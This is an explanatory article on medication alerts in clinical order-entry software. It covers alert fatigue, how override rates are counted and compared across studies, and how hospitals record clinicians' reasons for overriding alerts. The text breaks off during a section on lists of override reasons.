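# Clinician override rates of decision-support alerts and alert fatigue

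## Medication alerts, overrides and alert fatigue: the basic terms

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings while they work. Much of it consists of medication alerts, messages that appear when a prescriber orders a drug that may be unsafe for the patient. Most appear in computerized order entry (CPOE), the system in which clinicians enter prescriptions and other orders. They are meant to prevent adverse drug events, which are harms to patients from medicines. Order entry is a sensible place for alerts because, according to *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*, 56% to 71% of preventable adverse drug events originate in prescribing. Adverse drug events differ from errors, since many prescribing errors harm nobody and a correctly prescribed drug can still injure a patient.

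A clinician heeds an alert if they cancel or change the order in response, and overrides it if they continue with the order as written against the alert's advice. Clinicians override most of the alerts they see, so the override rate is a common measure of these systems. It is the number of overridden alerts divided by all alerts shown, unless a study states another denominator. A high rate is hard to interpret because the alerts may be poor, the clinicians may have stopped paying attention, or both. A similar difficulty arises when people approve or refuse the actions of AI agents.

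### One prescription, step by step

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has taken warfarin for years because of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to clots and strokes. Warfarin slows clotting, but the margin between a dose too low to protect her from a stroke and one high enough to cause bleeding is narrow. Her clinic monitors the effect with the international normalized ratio (INR), a blood test that compares her clotting time with a normal one, and aims for a result between 2 and 3. She now has a urinary infection, and her doctor chooses co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that combines trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole. Sulfamethoxazole inhibits a liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so warfarin accumulates over several days, raising her INR and her risk of bleeding.

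The doctor picks the antibiotic from a list and enters a dose. Before the order goes through, the software compares the new drug with the patient's record, especially her active medication list and her allergy list. The comparison uses structured data, meaning the coded entries in the record, and US certification guidance from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) does not require more. The check will probably miss the warfarin if another hospital started it and only a scanned letter mentions it.

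The software then looks for the pair of drugs in a knowledge base, a database of rules about which combinations, doses and conditions call for a warning. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* examined a system with about 5,000 active interaction rules at Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston. The rules came from commercial knowledge bases, and a committee within the network reviewed them. If a rule covers the pair, and the hospital has not switched off warnings at that level of severity, the rule fires and a window opens.

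Interaction alerts usually describe the interaction and the harm it could cause, and often recommend monitoring, a different dose or stopping a drug (Biady, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*). For this patient, the window might be labelled "major", name the two drugs, warn of bleeding, and advise another antibiotic or close monitoring of the INR. It also has buttons below the text to cancel the order, change it or continue, and perhaps a box for entering a reason.

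In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) reviewed twenty years of literature and put the results to a panel of experts from academic hospitals, knowledge-base vendors, and regulatory and professional bodies. They list three sensible responses to an interaction, taken from the interaction specialists Hansten and Horn: choose a drug that does not interact, reduce the consequences of the interaction, or watch the patient for signs of it. The doctor here could switch to an antibiotic with little effect on warfarin, keep co-trimoxazole and lower the warfarin dose during the course, or leave both doses alone and repeat the INR in three to five days. The last option may well be the best if the bacterium resists the alternative antibiotics or the patient cannot tolerate them.

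The alert counts as heeded only if the doctor switches to another antibiotic. Lowering the warfarin dose takes a separate order, so the antibiotic order stands and the log shows an override. The log also shows an override if the doctor plans to repeat the blood test, or closes the window unread and does nothing further. The panel that Phansalkar and colleagues convened noted that a clinician who overrides an alert may still arrange the right monitoring. It therefore wanted the alert text to include monitoring advice, though it did not think that the possibility of monitoring should lower an interaction's severity rating. Such advice is often missing. Phansalkar and colleagues cite earlier work by Hines and Warholak in which more than 35% of the pharmacy systems examined offered no strategy for managing an interaction.

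The example also shows that an overridden alert can still be relevant. An alert is relevant if, given the patient's circumstances, it warrants a change in the order or in the patient's care. If the warning prompts the doctor to order an extra blood test that she would otherwise have forgotten, it was relevant and useful even though she overrode it.

### Types of alert

Other medication alerts work the same way but make a different comparison. The Partners system checked for allergies, duplicate therapy, kidney failure and old age as well as interactions, and the system in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* also gave guidance on doses.

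| Alert type | What the software compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | The new drug with the patient's other medicines | Co-trimoxazole for a patient on warfarin |
| Allergy | The new drug with recorded allergies and reactions | Amoxicillin after a recorded reaction to penicillin |
| Duplicate | The new drug with others of the same ingredient or class | Naproxen for a patient who already takes ibuprofen |
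| Dose | The ordered amount and frequency with usual limits | Daily methotrexate for arthritis, where the usual schedule is weekly |
| Kidney function | The drug and dose with laboratory results | Metformin for a patient with advanced kidney disease |
| Age | The drug with the patient's age | A long-acting sedative for a patient of 85 |

Some alert types cover more than their names suggest. For certification purposes, ONC counts other adverse reactions under drug allergy, so a note that codeine once made a patient sick can produce the same kind of window as a note of a life-threatening reaction. The types also differ in how much information the software needs from the record. An interaction check can run on two drug names, whereas a kidney alert needs a recent laboratory value in a form the software can read. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* identifies interaction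 and allergy checks as the most affected by false positives.

Alerts can also be interruptive or passive. An interruptive alert stops the user's work until they respond. A passive alert is an icon, a flag or a line of coloured text that the user can consult or ignore. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Passive alerts often leave nothing in the log to count because they require no response, so override rates mostly describe interruptive alerts.

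A hard stop is an interruptive alert that the user cannot override, or can override only by taking a further step such as calling the pharmacy. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) studied a Japanese university hospital where doctors had to enter a password to proceed, which is a mild barrier for someone who knows the password. A hard stop that could not be overridden would have ruled out both plans in which the woman on warfarin receives co-trimoxazole, including the one that might suit her best.

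### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts that comes from receiving many of them, especially irrelevant or repeated ones. A clinician who has dismissed many pointless warnings may also dismiss an important one.

Definitions of alert fatigue differ on what declines and why. *Physicians' Perceptions* quotes van der Sijs, who describes a mental state that results from "alerts consuming too much time and mental energy" and can lead clinicians to override relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. This definition describes overload, which depends on the total burden of alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition that describes desensitization, in which a physician responds less to one type of alert as it recurs, and repetition matters more than the total number of alerts. If overload is the problem, removing any large group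 of alerts should help, but a doctor who has become desensitized to one warning needs that warning to become rarer or more accurate. The two problems can also reinforce each other, since the allergy review adds that fatigue with one type of alert may spread to others.

Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites about their experience of alerts and sorted the answers by stages of information processing, from noticing an alert to acting on it. Some doctors did not notice alerts, mainly passive ones. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and closed it without reading the rest, and many of these doctors did not feel fatigued by it. Others were fatigued by the effort of reading and interpreting each alert properly. A few had stopped habitually clicking through alerts after a mistake or a change of role, although one described gradually returning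 to the habit after a long period without problems. The sample was small and self-selected, recruited largely through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the study cannot show how common any of these experiences is. But the range of answers makes it hard to treat alert fatigue as something a doctor either has or lacks, and Newton and colleagues prefer to describe it as a continuum.

A quick dismissal is weak evidence of alert fatigue, though it is commonly treated as a sign of it. One hospital doctor told Biady and colleagues about a warning that came up almost daily for the standard drugs against nausea after surgery, and that doctors clicked past. Several of these drugs can lengthen the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle, and in rare cases set off a dangerous rhythm. The doctors may have become desensitized to the warning, or they may have been relying on a sound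 judgement that someone made long ago about a familiar combination and that did not need to be repeated every day.

Alarm fatigue is a related problem that arises from bedside monitors. These monitors sound an alarm when a heart rate, oxygen level or other reading crosses a set limit, or when a sensor slips off, and nurses who hear alarms all day may respond more slowly or turn the volume down. Everyone within earshot hears a monitor alarm, whereas a medication alert appears on one clinician's screen in response to something that clinician has just done, and usually concerns one order. Alarm studies therefore tend to measure whether and how fast staff respond, and their figures do not transfer to override rates.

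### Why the software warns so often

*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* describes the design of an alerting system as a balance between sensitivity, the ability to produce an alert whenever one is necessary, and specificity, the ability not to produce one otherwise. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 orders, 10 call for a warning. A rule set that catches all 10 and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990 will produce 109 alerts, 99 of them needless. When few orders are dangerous, even a fairly specific system gives mostly false warnings, and each rule added for completeness raises the proportion of false warnings unless it is very precise.

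Commercial knowledge bases still tend to favour completeness. The vendors who spoke to Phansalkar and colleagues said that studies of how likely an interaction is to cause harm are scarce, so they have to rely on package inserts, the official product information that comes with a drug. They said these were often out of date, inconsistent between countries and at odds with the medical literature. Product labels also tend to list more interactions than anyone has shown to matter clinically. Where trials exist for only some drugs in a class, compilers may extend the warning to the whole class. Phansalkar and colleagues cite work by Seidling and colleagues on interactions between statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) and other medicines, which found that replacing the dose limits on the labels with those in the published literature could have cut the number of alerts by 55%.

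The vendor also writes rules without knowing the patients they will apply to. The same database serves hospital wards with daily blood tests and clinics that see a patient twice a year, and a drug combination that is safe on the ward may be risky in the clinic. More specific rules are possible in principle. For example, itraconazole, an antifungal, interacts with certain stomach-acid drugs as a capsule but not as a solution, so a doctor who orders the solution need not see a warning. Rules that depend on the patient are harder to implement. A rule limited to patients with renal failure needs an agreed definition of renal failure and a link to the laboratory results in each hospital's record system. Some vendors complained to the panel that hospitals and record-system companies gave them little help with this.

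Hospitals could prune the rules themselves, but that takes clinical staff time, and a committee may have to repeat the review after each vendor update. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* notes that the people who manage a hospital's clinical software often have little or no control over the logic of a commercial vendor's interaction rules.

Fear of liability is another common explanation for needless alerts. If a patient bleeds after an interaction that the software failed to flag, the patient or a lawyer can point to the missing warning. Harm from needless warnings is spread across many clinicians and is much harder to trace to any one warning. A vendor or hospital that removes a warning therefore takes on a visible risk for a benefit that is hard to attribute to the removal. This reasoning does not show how often courts have held anyone liable for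 a missing alert. Phansalkar and colleagues also do not include lawsuits in their list of nine barriers to better interaction alerts, which are mostly about cost, data and disagreement between experts. Liability probably makes everyone more cautious about deleting rules, but the weak evidence behind the rules and the missing patient data would produce many needless alerts without it.

The regulatory reason is better supported, at least in the United States. From 2010, federal certification rules required electronic records to check for drug interactions and allergies (Code of Federal Regulations, section 170.302(a), 2014). According to *Drug Interaction Checks*, a government guidance sheet, the software had to generate notifications "automatically and electronically" and in real time at the point of care. The Medicare and Medicaid incentive programs reinforced the rule by paying doctors and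 hospitals for the "meaningful use" of certified records, and the first stage of meaningful use included these checks. The later version of the rule, in ONC's *§170.315(a)(4) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE*, requires the software to show contraindications before the clinician completes the order.

The rule explains why the software checks for interactions better than it explains how often the software interrupts clinicians. It applies only during order entry, so it does not require the software to repeat the warning when someone reviews the medication list. ONC lets developers decide how to display the warning. The software must also let authorised users or administrators adjust the severity level of interaction warnings, so hospitals can show fewer of them.

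Recent deregulation has left this arrangement largely in place. In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* does not list the interaction check for removal or revision. The final rule of October 28, 2026 reduced the removals to 14, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), which does not list the interaction check among them either. The rule does delete a reference to interaction and allergy checking from a separate criterion on decision support, but by the National Law Review's reading, certified software will continue to support the checks.

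## Counting overrides and comparing override rates

An override rate is the number of overridden alerts divided by the number of alerts shown, and it depends on how the analyst counts both. If an order fires the same warning three times, the analyst must decide whether to count one alert or three. The analyst must also decide whether to include passive alerts, and whether to count an override when a doctor keeps an order but carries out the monitoring the alert advised, as with the patient on warfarin. These decisions can change the override rate by tens of percentage points even if the doctors' actions are the same.

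### One log, four rates

Suppose a hospital's log for one week contains 100 orders that triggered interruptive alerts. Seventy triggered one alert each. The other 30 triggered three each, for example when the doctor chose the drug, entered the dose and signed the order. The log therefore contains 160 alerts. Doctors changed 14 of the single-alert orders, and 6 of the triple-alert orders at the third alert. They left the other 80 orders unchanged, but for 20 of those they arranged the monitoring that the alert advised.

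| What the analyst counts | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 140 of 160 | 87.5% |
| Only the first alert on each order | 86 of 100 | 86% |
| Each order, by whether it finally stood | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Each order, with advised monitoring as heeding | 60 of 100 | 60% |

The rate per alert is higher than the rate per order partly because 12 of the 140 overrides belong to orders that the doctor later changed. The rate per alert is useful for studying what clinicians do each time an alert window opens, and the rate per order for studying how many prescriptions went ahead despite a warning.

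Counting monitoring as heeding is harder in a rate per alert, because when an order triggers three alerts, the analyst must also decide whether one blood test counts as heeding one of them or all three. If each of the 20 monitored orders had triggered one alert, the rate per alert would fall from 87.5% to 75%. If each had triggered three and all three counted as heeded, it would fall to 50%.

Counting passive alerts raises the override rate, while counting hard stops lowers it. If the software also displayed 40 passive flags and no order changed, including them would raise the rate per alert to 90% (180 of 200), although nobody would know whether the doctors had seen them. Adding 40 hard stops that doctors could not override would instead lower it to 70% (140 of 200). A published rate is therefore much more useful when the paper also reports the numbers of orders, alerts and repeats and the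 types of alert, because readers can then recalculate it.

### What counts as heeding an alert

Monitoring matters most for drug interaction alerts, where it is often the recommended response. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. In 2020, inpatient orders there triggered 7,098 interaction alerts, and doctors overrode 6,551 of them, or 92%. The recorded reason was "will monitor as recommended" for 2,168 of the overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for another 1,781. Counting the promises to monitor as heeding the alert lowers the override rate to 62%, and counting the promised dose changes as well lowers it to 37%. But doctors may not act on the reason they pick from a menu, so the true rate may be higher than 37%.

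Clinicians also respond to alerts in ways that order logs don't record. Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman (2009), in *Clinicians’ Assessments of Electronic Medication Safety Alerts in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 300 Massachusetts clinicians who used a commercial prescribing system, and 184 replied. In the previous month, 63% had responded to alerts by doing something other than stopping or changing a prescription. Alerts had led 49% to counsel patients about possible reactions, 44% to look something up and 33% to change how they monitored a patient. Because these percentages count clinicians rather than alerts, and rely on recollection, they cannot be used to correct an override rate based on alerts. They do suggest that clinicians respond usefully to some of the alerts logged as overridden.

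Logs can also make doctors look more compliant than they were. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used only the log and put the override rate in a Seoul emergency department at 61.9%. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* later examined a sample of 382 passive alerts in the same department, of which 200 were logged as overridden and 182 as heeded. Three clinicians read the patients' records and also counted an override if a doctor dropped an order after the alert but prescribed the same thing for the same patient within 48 hours. On this definition, 355 of the 382 alerts (92.9%) were overridden, so at least 155 of the 182 apparently heeded alerts had not changed the treatment.

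The 92.9% rate covers only 20 medication alerts that the researchers chose from those doctors often overrode, rather than the whole department. The hospital had also changed its knowledge base since the earlier study. The alerts required no response, so a doctor who never noticed one counts the same as a doctor who read it and disagreed. Still, re-entered orders are common enough in this sample that anyone working from a log should look for them.

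Two studies published in 2026 show similar gaps between how doctors respond to an alert and what happens afterwards. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital where doctors revised 50,418 flagged prescriptions and left 73,496 unrevised, an override rate of 59%. However, only 69% of the revised prescriptions counted as successfully intercepted, while 8% of the unrevised ones also did. Overall, 67% of the flagged prescriptions were not intercepted.

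*Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* tested an alert for outpatients with bacterial sinusitis. The alert fired 3,037 times, and clinicians bypassed it 58 times, or about 2%. Only 30% of patients received the optimal antibiotic treatment, up from 7% in an earlier period when the software logged the alert without displaying it. The bypass rate is a share of alert firings and the treatment rate is a share of patients, so they are not directly comparable, but the low bypass rate is a poor guide to how many patients received the recommended treatment.

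Some orders would also have changed without any alert. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* measured this effect for alerts that prompt clinicians to add a missing diagnosis to a patient's problem list. Clinicians added the diagnosis in 22.1% of cases when the software showed the alert, and in 2.3% when it recorded the alert without showing it. About a tenth of the apparent responses would therefore have happened anyway. That share could be larger or smaller for medication alerts.

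### The most quoted rates

*Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac and colleagues, 2009) is the source of a much-cited override rate for outpatient prescribing in the United States. It analysed 233,537 alerts shown to 2,872 clinicians in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania from January to September 2006. All the clinicians used the same electronic prescribing system, and 6.6% of their attempts to prescribe produced an alert. They overrode 90.8% of interaction alerts and 77.0% of allergy alerts. The overall rate of about 91% almost entirely reflects interaction alerts, because fewer than 4,000 alerts were of any other kind, according to the counts in *Doctors override most e-Rx safety alerts* (O'Reilly, 2009).

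The severity label made little difference. Clinicians overrode 89.6% of high-severity interaction alerts, 92.7% of moderate ones and 92.9% of low-severity ones. Within the high-severity group, the override rate varied far more, from 57% to 98%, depending on which drug classes interacted. Isaac and colleagues found no significant difference between specialties, but the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were only 0.03 times as high if the patient had already received the drug. A clinic that mostly renews prescriptions could therefore have a much higher override rate than one that mostly starts them, even with identical software and equally careful doctors.

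O'Reilly wrote that doctors proceeded "as if the alert had never appeared", but an order log cannot show that. Saul Weingart, a co-author of the analysis, told him that the doctors were not being reckless and that too many alerts were irrelevant to their patients. Weingart may be right, but acceptance figures alone do not establish his explanation either.

Rates elsewhere are often somewhat lower. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. Direct observation avoids some problems of log data, though people may behave differently when watched. In Catalan primary care, *Safer prescription of drugs* found that 28% of safety alerts between 2016 and 2018 led to a changed prescription, so 72%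 were overridden.

A single rule can dominate a hospital's override rate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021. Almost half of these alerts (49.8%) concerned one combination, two kinds of anticoagulant that a patient may take while switching from one to the other. Refining that rule could considerably change the hospital's overall rate, even if prescribers responded to the other alerts exactly as before.

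### A range from 23 studies

For a wider view, many papers cite Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. They searched five databases for studies published from 2000 to early 2019 and included 23 in English that examined both overrides and the reasons for them. Override rates in these studies ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Poly and colleagues did not combine the results into an average, and the studies covered different alerts in settings that included intensive care units, children's hospitals and outpatient clinics. They also gave ranges by type of alert:

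| Alert type | Override rates across studies |
|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% |
| Allergy | 46% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% |
| Older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% |

The ranges partly reflect which alerts each study included. The lowest allergy figure, 46%, is the inpatient rate from a study that covered only alerts for definite anaphylaxis, a life-threatening reaction. The outpatient rate in that study was 68.8%. Both ends of the range for older patients come from intensive care studies with the same lead researcher, one covering 2009 to 2011 and the other 2016 to 2017. The rate fell from 87% to about 2% between them, more likely because the software or the counting changed than because the doctors did.

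The review is also unreliable for individual figures, because its table of study characteristics and its table of rates by alert type disagree. For one study of interaction alerts by Cho and colleagues, the rate is 89.4% in the first table and 71.7% in the second. A study by Rehr and colleagues has an overall rate of 66%, although its rates by type run from about 80% to 87%. For *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, the review gives both 53.4% and 60%. The correct figure is 60%, since the paper's abstract reports that doctors accepted 40% of the alerts. The upper end of the allergy range is 95%, but the highest allergy rate in the review's own table is 91.2%.

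Both ends of the headline range, 46.2% and 96.2%, appear inconsistent with the rates listed for individual alert types. An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for each type, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. The study behind the 96.2% has no listed type above 96%, a small discrepancy that rounding may partly explain. The 46.2% comes from Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, for which the review lists rates by type of 51.9% to 81.9%. The overall rate could still be correct if other alert types in that study had very low rates. But a later Saudi paper gives about 73% for allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts in what appears to be the same study. It would be unwise to quote 46.2% as the lowest rate without checking the original.

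### Alerts per 100 drugs ordered

That Saudi paper is Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. It covers two hospitals in Riyadh from June 2015 to December 2017, when doctors ordered 5.1 million drugs and the software produced 4.4 million alerts. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. The paper also reports how often the software interrupted people, which the override rate leaves out:

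| Patients | Alerts per 100 drugs ordered | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 38 | 97.8% |
| Inpatients | 323 | 93.6% |

The outpatient system has a slightly higher override rate, but a doctor ordering 100 drugs would face more than eight times as many alerts on the wards as in the clinics. The middle column is therefore much more useful to a hospital that wants to reduce the burden on its staff.

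Duplicate warnings made up 80% of the alerts. Some arose from the way doctors entered doses. For example, a doctor who wanted 9 mg of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which the software could treat as duplicates. Switching off every duplicate alert would have cut the total from 87 alerts per 100 drugs to about 18, but the override rate would have risen slightly, from 95.2% to 96.9%, because doctors overrode the remaining alerts more often. A large reduction in interruptions can therefore fail to lower the override rate. This doesn't justify removing all duplicate alerts, since some may have been useful.

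### Why some rates are unusually low

Low override rates are worth examining because they might indicate better alerts. One example comes from Sanford Health, an American health system that uses genetic test results in its alerts. Some people have variants of the CYP2C9 gene that slow the breakdown of ibuprofen, celecoxib, meloxicam and some related painkillers. The drugs can then accumulate and make side effects such as stomach bleeding more likely. When a doctor orders one of these drugs for a patient with such a variant, the alert explains the problem and suggests naproxen instead.

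In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), Massmann, Petry and colleagues examined 2,361 of these alerts from May 2020 to December 2024. Doctors overrode 882, or 37%. The override rate was 4% in emergency care (3 of 75) and 52% in family and internal medicine (523 of 1,008).

The counting method probably lowered the overall override rate. The alert removed the painkiller by default, so a doctor who clicked through without reading might appear to have heeded it. With many other alerts, the same click would count as an override. A reduced dose or a switch to another painkiller, including an opioid, also counted as acceptance. Massmann and colleagues think many of the opioids came from standard order sets and that doctors would have prescribed them anyway.

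The same counting rules applied to every department, so they cannot explain the gap between departments, but patients' histories explain much of it. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken one of these painkillers before, and only 4% for patients who had not. The rate was about 75% for patients with a prescription in the previous 409 days. Emergency doctors probably start more of these drugs, whereas family doctors often renew them for patients who already tolerate them. Family and internal medicine still had 2.7 times the odds of an override after adjustment for prior use and other factors, so differences between the doctors or their patients remain. The alerts may well be better than ordinary ones, but 40% of them were for new users of the drugs, which sharply lowered the overall override rate.

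Even the 60% figure depends on whether alerts or responses are counted. A doctor could respond to one alert in several ways, such as by lowering the dose and adding another painkiller, so the 2,361 alerts produced 2,842 recorded responses. Among patients with earlier prescriptions, doctors continued the painkiller after 60% of alerts, but this made up only 51% of responses.

A second low figure, an overall override rate of 26%, is harder to explain. Seliaman and Albahly (2023), in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, analysed 46,212 alerts from 2018 at a hospital in Al Ahsa, Saudi Arabia. Physicians overrode 21.9% of alerts in the emergency room, 25.8% on the wards and 28.8% in outpatient care. The paper contrasts these rates with the 49% to 96% that researchers often quote from a 2006 review.

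The Al Ahsa system interrupted doctors much less often than the one in Riyadh. Its figures by job grade imply about 5.5 alerts per 100 orders (3.6 for consultants, 5.4 for staff physicians and 7.4 for residents). Fewer interruptions might have made doctors more willing to read each alert, but a low volume of alerts does not seem to be enough to keep override rates low. The Medina hospital had fewer than 8 interaction alerts per 100 orders and a 92% override rate, and the American outpatient clinicians saw alerts on 6.6% of prescription attempts and overrode about 91% of them.

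The mix of alerts does not explain the result either. About 40% of the Al Ahsa alerts concerned major interactions. If doctors there had overridden these as often as the American clinicians overrode high-severity interactions, they would have overridden about 16,500 of them, but the hospital recorded only about 12,000 overrides across all alert types. Either the hospital's interaction rules were much better chosen, its doctors responded very differently, or its database counted overrides differently.

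Seliaman and Albahly credit the low rates partly to good access to patients' medical histories. Their evidence is a survey of 116 staff, 70% of them pharmacists, about their intention to use the system, which cannot show why physicians accepted particular alerts. They also do not define an override. If the database recorded an override only when a doctor entered a justification, or missed orders that doctors cancelled and re-entered, it would understate the rate. A difference in counting seems the most likely explanation for the low rates, but a hospital would have to compare a sample of these alerts with the final prescriptions to confirm this.

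### A change of software in intensive care

Comparing the same units before and after a software change avoids some of these difficulties. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) studied three adult intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, comparing October to December 2011 with the same months of 2015. The hospital had spent years tailoring its home-built system with feedback from users and an expert committee before it moved to a commercial one in 2015.

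| Measure | Home-built system, 2011 | Commercial system, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 42,097 | 36,800 |
| Overridden alerts, four types | 1,030 | 5,535 |
| Overridden interaction alerts | 326 | 4,566 |
| Override rate for interaction alerts | 72.9% | 97.0% |
| Override rate for allergy alerts | 90.7% | 93.4% |

The two systems' override rates for interaction alerts cover different sets of alerts. The home-built system treated the most serious interactions as hard stops, which the study excluded because doctors could not override them. The commercial system had no hard stops and showed many interactions that the old one had filtered out. It also displayed all alerts together when the doctor signed the orders, so dismissing several at once counted as several overrides. Repeated alerts also inflated the increase in overrides. Counting each distinct alert once per patient reduces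 the overridden interaction alerts to 148 in the old system and 1,390 in the commercial one, a ninefold rise instead of fourteenfold.

Wong and colleagues also compared three groups of interactions that appeared in both systems, all involving drugs that can lengthen the QT interval. Override rates rose from 67% to 98% for combinations with amiodarone, from 68% to 93% with ondansetron, and from 73% to 96% with haloperidol, so the extra alert types cannot account for the whole increase. The researchers take this as support for greater alert fatigue under the commercial system, but the option to dismiss alerts in bulk could also have raised override rates. They reviewed 43 overridden alerts for contraindicated combinations in which the patient had received both drugs and found no adverse drug events, but the sample was small.

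The number of heeded alerts changed much less than the override rate. The published figures imply that the old system showed about 450 interaction alerts that doctors could override, and that doctors heeded about 120 of them. The new, commercial system showed about 4,700, roughly ten times as many, and doctors heeded about 140. A reader who saw only the override rate could wrongly conclude that the doctors had almost stopped responding to warnings.

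## Recording why clinicians override

An override rate doesn't show why clinicians overrode the alerts, so many order entry systems prompt them for a reason. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found little research on the purpose of collecting reasons, but they list four common motives. A recorded reason documents that the prescriber knew of the danger, which may matter in a malpractice claim. It can spare the pharmacist a phone call to check the order. Having to justify an override may make the prescriber reconsider. The people who maintain the alerts can also use the reasons to find rules that need fixing.

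A reason that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. For example, "Benefit outweighs risk" documents that the prescriber knew of the danger, but a pharmacist can check little from it, and it doesn't show the maintenance team anything to fix.

### Ways of asking

| What the software asks for | Cost to the clinician | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | None beyond the click to continue | Counts of overrides only |
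| A reason from an optional list | A click or two, for those willing | Reasons for some overrides, possibly untypical ones |
| A reason from a compulsory list | A click or two on every override | A reason for every override, including some picked only to close the window |
| Free text | Typing | Details that no list anticipated, which someone must read and sort |
| A reason for severe alerts only | Extra work on fewer alerts | Reasons for the riskiest orders and nothing about the rest |

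One of the ten US sites that Wright and colleagues studied required clinicians to give a reason every time they overrode an interaction alert, and it collected 1.34 million reasons in 2016. Even at two seconds each, entering them would have taken clinicians about 740 hours.

At the eight sites where reasons were optional, clinicians gave a reason for 8% to 82% of overrides, depending on the site. The sites with the lowest and highest rates both offered three options, so the length of the list does not explain the difference. An analyst who has reasons for 8% of overrides cannot assume that the other 92% happened for the same reasons.

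Many systems offer a list of reasons with an "other" option and a box for comments. Clinicians often leave the box empty. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, clinicians chose "other" for 98 overrides and explained only 18 of them.

### Compulsory free text at six Veterans Affairs centres

Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied 291,890 overrides made between July 2003 and June 2004 for outpatient prescriptions at six US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centres. The VA's software graded interactions as "critical" or "significant". A prescriber who overrode a critical alert had to type a reason into a blank field, while a significant alert usually had no such field. The software then sent the order and the reason to a pharmacist for approval.

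After merging duplicate messages about the same pair of drugs, the researchers had 15,848 reasons, which two pharmacists sorted into 14 categories. The most common category was overrides with no reason. In the next three, prescribers noted that the patient already took both drugs, that they were monitoring the patient, or that they knew about the interaction. The pharmacists also judged whether each reason would help a colleague who had to approve the order. They counted a reason as useful only if it made clear that the prescriber knew of the interaction and had taken steps to limit the harm.

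The field for override reasons was compulsory, but 53% of critical overrides had no recorded reason, probably because the software accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key as an answer. About 43% of the reasons that prescribers typed were useful, so only 20% of critical overrides had a useful reason.

The other typed reasons left out information the pharmacist needed. A pharmacist who reads "patient has been taking combination" cannot tell whether the patient has tolerated it, and one who reads "prescriber aware of interaction" cannot tell what the prescriber plans to do. The pharmacist would have to call the prescriber to find out. Grizzle and colleagues suspect that pharmacists let many of these orders through instead, for fear of raising too many false alarms, but they did not measure what pharmacists did. They also acknowledge that prescribers may have skipped the field because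 they knew pharmacists could open the full record. Eight years later, *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) still described override reasons as frequently ambiguous to pharmacists.

The VA paper probably misstates the share of overrides that concerned critical alerts, which it gives as 72%. It also reports that prescribers gave no reason for 53% of critical overrides, 96% of significant overrides, and 84% of all overrides. These three figures are consistent only if about 28% of overrides were critical. If 72% had been critical, the overall figure would be 65%. The 72% therefore appears to be the share of overrides that concerned significant alerts. The percentages within the critical group do not depend on it.

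### Pick lists at ten American sites

Grizzle and colleagues suggested drop-down menus as a remedy, but hospitals had no standard menu to adopt. In *Drug-Drug Interaction Override reasons*, a post on an informatics forum, Sittig recalled that every organisation in an earlier project had its own list of override reasons, and that two colleagues had asked for the "best set". He and Wright then gathered data on 3.1 million interaction alerts from 2016. Clinicians overrode 91% of them and picked a listed reason for 2.0 million of the overrides.

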